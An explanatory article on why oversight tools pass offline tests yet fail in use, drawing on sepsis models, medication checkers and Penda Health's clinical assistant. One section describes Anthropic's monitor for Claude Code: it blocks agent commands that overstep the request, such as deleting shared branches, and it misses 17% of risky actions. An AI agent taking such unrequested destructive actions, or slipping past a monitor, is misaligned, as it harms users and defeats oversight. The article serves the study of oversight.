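# Why AI oversight tools that pass offline tests can fail in use

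## Oversight tools and what an offline score measures

An oversight tool is software that checks the work of a person or an AI system and raises a flag, or alert, when it detects a likely error or harm. Hospitals use such tools to check prescriptions and scans. AI companies use them to watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little human input. Developers usually test a tool first on stored cases whose correct answers they already know, and report how well its flags matched those answers. A good score does not guarantee that the tool prevents harm. Live cases may differ from the stored ones, people may ignore the flags, and people may check less carefully when they know software is also checking. Medicine has the longest record of tools that helped less in use than their test scores suggested.

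*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which helps hospital pharmacists in South Korea review orders for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding at the wrong dose. Every hour, the tool checks new orders against written rules, such as dose limits for patients with poor kidney function. A machine-learning model also estimates the probability that a pharmacist would need to step in. Flagged orders go to a dashboard with the reason for each flag, and a pharmacist decides whether to contact the prescriber.

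For AI agents, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that monitors Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, but not the agent's own explanation. It blocks commands that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a vague request to tidy up old ones. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, and the software brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Unlike the pharmacists' dashboard, which only advises, this monitor acts before a person is involved.

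### The tool, the person with the tool, and the outcome

Evaluators can measure the tool alone by comparing its flags with the right answers. They can also measure the person and tool together by counting the errors that remain after the person has seen the flags and decided what to do. Or they can measure the final outcome, such as how many patients bled or how many databases an agent deleted.

When a tool performs well on its own, the person using it gets only part of the benefit. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people in most experiments with alarm systems rely on their own judgement more than they should. As a result, a person using an alarm often tells good cases from bad less accurately than the alarm does alone.

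Researchers rarely measure the final outcomes that patients care about. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. It links 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and three to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. It relies on links from the agency's own summary pages to find trials, so the true count may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that such evaluations are rare. Jeong and colleagues state that their anticoagulant study did not evaluate bleeding, clots or any reduction in prescribing errors.

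### Retrospective, silent and live evaluation

Retrospective evaluation, also called offline evaluation, scores the tool on stored cases with known outcomes. A silent trial, or shadow mode, runs the tool on live cases and logs its flags without showing them to anyone who could act on them. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe a silent trial as building the system into the hospital's working software without affecting patient care. Live evaluation measures results while people see the flags and can act on them.

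A silent trial can expose problems that tests on stored records can miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists unreliable delivery of inputs, data that go missing in real time, delays, and more alerts than staff could handle. The same review warns against treating the word "prospective" as evidence of benefit when a system only runs alongside care. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* (Wilson, Natali and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluations by whether people are asked to respond to the tool. By that criterion, a silent trial belongs with offline tests, even though it runs on live data. Medicine increasingly treats these evaluations as successive stages, with randomised trials towards the end.

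### Scoring the tool alone

In an invented example, a tool checks 10,000 cases, of which 200 contain an error. The base rate, the share of all cases that contain the error, is 2%. The tool's sensitivity, the share of errors that it flags, is 90%, so it flags 180 errors and misses 20. Its specificity, the share of sound cases that it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 sound cases, or 490. The tool raises 670 flags in all, of which 180 are correct. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is about 27%.

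Nearly three flags in four are false, then, from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The low base rate is responsible. If only 20 of the 10,000 cases contained an error, the same tool would raise 18 correct flags and 499 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 3.5%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, while granting that a change of population can shift them too. (Real tools do lose accuracy when they move from stored to live cases.)

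The anticoagulant tool shows how the base rate affects positive predictive value in real data. At the first hospital, 12 of 466 orders (2.6%) needed a pharmacist to step in. The tool flagged 88 orders, including all 12 of these, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 83.3% and a positive predictive value of 13.6%. At the second hospital, specificity was lower, at 74.2%, but the positive predictive value was higher, at 26.5%, because errors were more than three times as common there. The 100% sensitivity at the first hospital is uncertain because it is based on only 12 errors, and the lower bound of its confidence interval is 73.5%.

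Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a cut-off. Many tools score each case, and their developers choose the score at which the tool flags a case. A lower cut-off catches more errors but adds more false flags. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs as the chance that the tool scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. We can't calculate the invented tool's AUROC from the 90% and 95% figures because they describe a single cut-off.

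AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, so a model can have a respectable AUROC even when most of its flags are false. *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning* used 5.8 million medication orders, of which staff had voided 0.5%. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.80. But at a positive predictive value of 10%, meaning nine in ten flags would be false, the models caught only about 20% of the errors.

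Researchers who build monitors for language models use different names for much the same quantities. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm risk, which is one minus specificity, and a missed detection risk, which is one minus sensitivity. It measures both over a whole sequence of steps and counts an alarm at any step, so the false alarm rate can be much higher than it would be for a single step. Anthropic reports that its monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions. If false blocks were independent, a session of 200 harmless actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one.

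Anthropic also reports that the monitor let through 17% of risky actions in a separate set of 52. These two figures are not enough to calculate the monitor's positive predictive value, the share of its blocks that are correct, because two separately collected sets don't show how common risky actions are in use. If one action in a hundred were risky, about 68% of blocks would be correct. If one in a thousand were risky, about 17% of blocks would be correct.

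### Adding the people

None of these measures involves a person's response. Determining whether people catch more errors with the tool than without it requires four quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| s | the tool's sensitivity | 0.90 |
| c | share of correct flags that lead to a correction | 0.48 |
| u1 | share of unflagged errors that people still catch | 0.30 |
| u0 | share of all errors that people caught before the tool existed | 0.50 |

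With the tool in place, people correct a share s·c of all errors because of flags, and a further share (1 − s)·u1 through their own checking. The tool helps only if

s·c + (1 − s)·u1 > u0

In the invented example, the tool has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 180 of the 200 errors. People correct 48% of the flagged errors (about 86) and 30% of the 20 unflagged ones (6), for a total of about 92. Before the tool, they corrected half of the 200, or 100, so about eight more errors go uncorrected with the tool than without it.

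The break-even value of c is (u0 − (1 − s)·u1)/s, which here is (0.50 − 0.03)/0.90, or about 0.52. People must act on more than 52% of the correct flags for the tool to help. They could correct fewer flagged errors than they used to find unaided because the correct flags arrive mixed with 490 false ones, and someone who has dismissed a long run of false flags may well dismiss the next correct one too.

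Even if the software's sensitivity were 100%, people would correct 48% of the 200 errors, or 96, which is still fewer than 100.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) works out this limit for software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. Its equation gives the probability that a reader misses a cancer, split by whether the software marked it. The left side of the inequality above is one minus that probability. The paper points out that improving the software alone cannot bring the overall miss rate below the rate at which readers miss cancers that the software marked.

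In their numerical illustration, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases lowers the readers' overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases without a mark from the software. The same cut on the difficult cases lowers the rate to 17.1%. Which cases the tool improves on can therefore matter more than its average improvement.

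Strigini and colleagues also warn that readers who notice that the software has improved may become less attentive, so it isn't safe to put a new s into the formula and keep the old c and u1. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that human-factors researchers use "reliance" for the tendency to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Strong reliance leads to a low u1, but u1 could also be low because the 20 errors that the tool missed are hard ones, which people would have missed anyway.

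The break-even value of c depends heavily on u0, which is very low for some tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted among the agent's permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. With those figures, the break-even value of c is about 15% if people catch nothing that the monitor misses, and lower if they catch some of it. Either value is far easier to reach than 52%. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the experiment compared people alone with the monitor alone, so it did not measure c or u1.

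### Which terms each test can measure

An offline test measures s and specificity. It cannot measure c or u1, because nobody saw the flags while working on the cases. A silent trial measures s and specificity again on live cases, and can also measure u0, because people are still working without the tool. That requires someone to check every case independently, including those that neither the tool nor the staff questioned.

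Records often omit the errors that people missed. In the data that Jeong and colleagues used to develop their tool, an order counted as an error if a pharmacist had intervened, so orders with errors that the pharmacists overlooked were labeled as sound. With such labels, u0, the share of known errors that people caught, equals one by construction, and no tool could appear to catch anything they missed. For the later validation, at least two pharmacists reviewed every order afresh, which took so much work that each test period covered only one to five days.

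Live use produces an acceptance rate, which resembles c but is the share of all flags that people act on, not just the correct ones. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a trial of MedAware, a commercial prescription checker. It raised 282 flags on 78,017 prescriptions and led to 135 prescriptions being stopped or changed, an acceptance rate of a little under half. The acceptance rate and c can differ widely. If people in the invented example acted on 48% of correct flags and no false ones, their acceptance rate would be only 13%.

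Users can also accept a tool's flag without changing the decision it flagged. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied a tool that flags drugs with no matching diagnosis on file. Physicians at a Taiwanese hospital accepted 57% of its flags over a year, but they could accept a flag by adding the missing diagnosis to the record and leaving the drug unchanged.

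The inequality also leaves out the harm from false flags, which take up time and occasionally lead someone to change a case that was correct. If c in the invented example rises to 0.60, people correct 114 errors, 14 more than before the tool. But if they also wrongly changed 3% of the 490 falsely flagged cases, they would create about 15 new errors, which would cancel the gain if all errors are equally serious. An offline test can estimate how many false flags to expect, but measuring how often people act on them requires live evaluation.

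## When the tool is less accurate on live cases

The inequality above treats s, the tool's sensitivity, as a known value. Developers estimate it in an offline test, and their estimate can be too high for the hospital that installs the tool. They may have counted different cases as errors than the hospital would, tested on healthier patients, or used cleaner data. Any of these differences can make the tool less accurate at the hospital, even before staff respond to its flags. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in software that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills.

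### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which the software alerts staff. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers report a much lower figure, an AUROC of 0.63, for the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). With a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Those counts give a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

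Staff would have learned little from many of the correct flags. Of the 843 sepsis patients that the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 the model flagged, including those without sepsis.

Clinicians' reactions to the alerts probably don't explain the Michigan study's result. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that the study left out stays in which the software could have alerted staff. A larger analysis in the same paper, at the same hospital, kept such stays and found almost the same AUROC, 0.62. The Michigan study was retrospective, so the gap between its 0.63 and Epic's figures is between two offline tests, which used different hospitals and definitions of sepsis.

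Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag more patients, and had ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false flags, but it would not have caught more sepsis cases or changed the AUROC. The study's cut-off of 6 was also the one the hospital used for its own alerts, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

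Epic also pointed to the 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a fairer point, since a warning could matter most for those patients. But staff would have had to find them among 6,971 flagged stays.

Results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan's result was not a fluke. TechTarget describes a pooled analysis in which several Epic models, including the sepsis model, had lower average AUROCs in independent studies than the company had reported.

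### A different definition of the outcome

To score a sepsis model, researchers need a rule for which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objects to both choices in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic's rule also leaves out sepsis that clinicians missed, much as the anticoagulant tool's training data left out errors that pharmacists overlooked.

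The Michigan team instead used criteria closer to those of US federal health agencies. According to Singh, the two sides disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating its results.

A later study shows how much such a choice can matter. Epic released a second version of the model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran this version silently across the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston and compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis:

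| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases among 198,494 visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | federal reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and the software were the same in every row, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC came only from the definition of sepsis. The model had a higher AUROC under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, even though the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. But at cut-offs that balanced misses against false flags, its positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under SEP-1, which counts fewer than half as many cases.

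It's unclear how much of the original dispute is due to definitions. Michigan's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's. That gap is larger than the spread in Boston, but Dutta and colleagues tested the newer version and did not try billing codes.

### Inputs that already reflect clinicians' suspicions

The first version of Epic's model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect a serious infection. The order raises the patient's score, and if the model flags the patient, who later meets the criteria for sepsis, the flag counts as a correct prediction in an offline test. On the ward, the same flag would go to a doctor who had already started treatment. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer.

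Kamran and colleagues took data from 77,582 hospital stays, discarded every score after a given point and recalculated the model's accuracy. Their sign that clinicians had recognised the problem was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
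|---|---|---|---|
| all scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| only those before the first sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it overstates what the model could predict. The second row shows the result of the usual test for such a model, but in 85% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the criteria were met. When scores from after those orders were also excluded, the model did no better than guessing.

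That last drop may reflect sparse data as well as leakage, because the software has less information earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of recognition, against 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If sparse data hurt both models equally, it would account for about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, and the model's reliance on clinicians' orders would account for the remaining 0.06. This rough split suggests that removing the leaky inputs would not by itself have produced a useful early warning.

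The second version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

The Boston results are mixed. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy held up before treatment, and under Sepsis-3 it held up when they dropped the scores that followed blood culture or antibiotic orders. But when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Some leakage may remain, or the model may again have had too little data that early.

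### A different mix of patients

University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of the first version of the Epic sepsis model across nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. The model performed worse in hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients.

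Where sepsis is more common, a larger share of the flags should be correct. But hospitals with more sepsis may also have patients whose sepsis is harder to detect, which would lower that share.

The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied also differ in this way, even though each had retrained the second version on its own records. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases in their analysis.

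| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Cut-off for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

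The two systems with the lowest AUROCs are referral centres for complex cases. Their patients also tended to develop sepsis later, and sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival. The cut-offs matter just as much in practice. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37.

Averaging over many patients can hide the same problem within a single hospital system. The overall AUROC of 0.89 in Boston includes everyone who came to an emergency department. In 68% of the visits the patient went home, and most of those patients were easy to score as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The second figure is more useful to a hospital that wants the tool mainly for its wards.

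A tool's inputs can mean different things in different departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* tested which clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis in each service of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements had such a link, compared with only 38% in intensive care. Significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages don't directly measure how useful each signal is. Still, simple scores with fixed rules were less accurate in departments where their component measurements were weaker signals of sepsis, while machine-learning models were more stable.

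The mix of patients also changes over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked the first version's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped once the pandemic began, even though hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had fewer patients. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated sepsis from other cases about equally well in patients with and without COVID-19. Staff can therefore face many more alerts without any fall in AUROC.

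### Changed data formats

A model can also fail because of a technical change that no clinician would think to mention. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine doesn't drain properly. The condition often resolves by itself, but some infants have a blockage that needs surgery. The model estimates from ultrasound images which kidneys are blocked, and the team hoped it would spare infants without a blockage from invasive tests.

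Researchers built an AI tool from images of 1,643 kidneys and tested it on a random fifth of that data. The AUROC was 0.90, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, they ran a silent trial on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital. On these 523 kidneys, the AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

Sensitivity, the share of obstructed kidneys that the model caught, had risen to 100% because the model flagged every kidney. Its specificity was therefore 0%. Anyone who monitored only sensitivity would have thought the model was improving.

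The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61 before. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the software had cropped and adjusted them as before.

The team tested possible causes one at a time. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The file format had caused almost all of the loss. The original images were JPEGs, a format that discards some detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without the information on age and side.

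The team had found the fix by trying changes on the same 523 kidneys, so the recovered figure needed a fresh test. They retrained the model on the old and new images together and ran a second silent trial on more patients. The AUROC was 0.91, and 0.92 for the version that used only images. Both results reflect the extra training data as well as the corrected format.

The original test could not have revealed the fault because its images were a random fifth of the same JPEG collection that supplied the training images. The team found the fault without exposing any patient to the faulty predictions, which is a large part of the case for requiring silent trials.

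### Missing and late inputs

Stored records are usually complete by the time a researcher opens them, but on a live ward the software has to produce a score from whatever data has arrived so far.

The second version of Epic's model needs a complete blood count, a routine lab test, to give reliable scores in the first hour of care. Epic advises disregarding scores from that hour if the result isn't back. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they excluded every patient who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and process blood, so the same software covers a different share of cases at each one.

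The 60% sensitivity in the table applies only to the patients who remained. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, which is about 42% of all sepsis cases. At Emory, the same calculation gives about 54%. A hospital that planned around the 60% would overestimate how many sepsis cases the tool flags, and the patients missing from its estimate would be those who became ill fastest.

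Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) made a similar exclusion in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which evaluated the second version in silent mode at three hospitals around Boston. They left out 119 stays because the model produced its first score only at the onset of sepsis, and kept 1,049 sepsis cases. The tool therefore had no chance to warn clinicians in roughly one case in ten, and its reported sensitivity excludes those cases.

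### Scoring whole stays or single predictions

For the second version, independent results broadly match the developer's. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.89. These researchers used Sepsis-3, the definition on which Epic had built the model, and their hospitals had retrained it on local records. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version, without local retraining, and still got 0.86. That hints that agreeing on a definition did more than retraining to close the gap, although the hospitals differ too much to be sure. (At the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, staff could see the new model's alerts, which may have influenced who received a sepsis label.)

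All of these AUROCs treat a hospital stay as one case, but the model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers usually take one score for the whole stay, normally the highest. A patient who sets off ten false alerts in a week therefore counts as a single false positive, even though staff would have to deal with all ten.

Tuttle and colleagues therefore scored the same data a second way. For every hour of each stay, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC dropped from 0.86 to 0.62, and the positive predictive value dropped from 14.5% to 4%. False alerts rose from six to 24 for each correct one.

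The 0.62 is probably at the low end. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four, each using their own method to score individual predictions. Both studied locally retrained versions. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged results hour by hour, so the tendency of sepsis to appear soon after arrival did little to raise the model's score. The studies' results are much closer on false alerts. At the cut-offs Wong and colleagues used, only 2% to 4% of the model's positive predictions came within four hours of sepsis.

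The same difference appeared with the first version. Michigan staff would have had to assess eight patients per sepsis case if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, to find those who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

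Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for a while after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell further, to 0.53. They suspect that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced the alerts that would have come just before onset.

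## When correct alerts do not improve outcomes

An accurate alert can fail to help a patient because staff respond too late or not at all, or because even a prompt response makes no difference. The best-documented example is AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Researchers have run almost every kind of test on it, from an audit of its early output to a randomised trial. Most of its users are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of study and a supervised internship.

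### From the first audit to live use

Penda introduced the first version of its clinical decision support tool in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button during the visit if they wanted feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's quality team scored the tool's output in 100 randomly chosen cases, from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not score one because the notes had too little detail. It judged none of the advice unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors saw many cases in which the clinician had not followed correct, practical advice.

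*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which trained physicians checked 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before Penda replaced the first version of the tool. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these it had reached the final notes. Penda's audit had found no harmful advice in 99 cases. If the true rate there had also been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been less than one in a thousand, so the audit's small size doesn't explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, or the tool had changed in between. The physicians also found that clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases.

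Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians would get advice without having to ask for it. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and shows a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow is a bell the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change their decision.

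Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, closing a red pop-up triggered a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red pop-up. Penda found both problems in testing. It found a third only after launch, by watching clinicians at work. With many people using the tool at once, responses had become so slow that the advice often came too late. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds. An offline test of the advice's content would have missed all three problems.

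### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, with its colours hidden. The two groups handled nearly 40,000 visits.

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on alerts was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the notes was red. When a clinician fixes the problem behind a red alert, the next check is usually yellow or green. A high rate can mean that clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or disagreed with them. The comparison is the rate in the shadow-mode group, where nobody sees the alerts.

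At first the left-in-red rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed a number of red alerts, judged most of them sound and began coaching clinicians in March. Respected colleagues presented cases in which an alert had improved care, and each clinician saw how their own left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. Coaches also asked clinicians who wrote their notes after visits to write them while the patient was still there, when the advice could still affect care.

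The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in the shadow-mode group. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool altogether.

The left-in-red rate depends on the tool's own ratings, so a clinician might clear a red alert by writing a fuller note without treating the patient differently. The researchers therefore asked 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, to rate 5,666 of the visits. Treatment errors were 4.3% less common with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 12.7% less common afterwards. In absolute terms, the later error rate was about 50% of visits with the tool and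 about 57% without it.

The physicians' 57% error rate includes problems such as missing patient education or follow-up plans as well as wrong drugs. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. They judged the visits only from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in treatment may reflect better notes.

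Clinicians' first drafts changed too. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. Both groups' notes went through the same software, so a change to the software can't explain the difference. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out, which is the opposite of the skill loss many researchers fear from automation. Clinicians may also have learned which details to write down to avoid a red alert.

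Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those prescribed only appropriate medicines), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

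Two patients died after visits that set off red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the shadow-mode group and couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Several alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. The infant's clinician had the tool, but the visit took place early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always display properly. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

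### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, separate trial that ran from April to July 2025, with patient outcomes as its main measure. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Interviewers who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians then decided which patients had experienced a treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

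Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failures.

Results look slightly better without the tool in the raw percentages, but better with it after adjustment. This can happen when the groups contain different mixes of patients. In the following invented example, patients at clinic A are more likely to have a treatment failure than patients at clinic B, whoever sees them.

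| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse in the total because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. In the real trial, the two groups were also unevenly split between clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw total would make the tool look worse than it was.

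The adjusted figure is the better estimate because the trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. It was also the main analysis, and was not chosen because it looked more favourable. Adjusting for factors such as patients' age and diagnosis as well gave an odds ratio of 0.72, and the interval still included 1.

In a separate analysis by clinic, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

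Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That matches the adjusted odds ratio, but few readers would guess from this that there were eight more failures with the tool than without it.

### What clinicians did with the alerts in the trial

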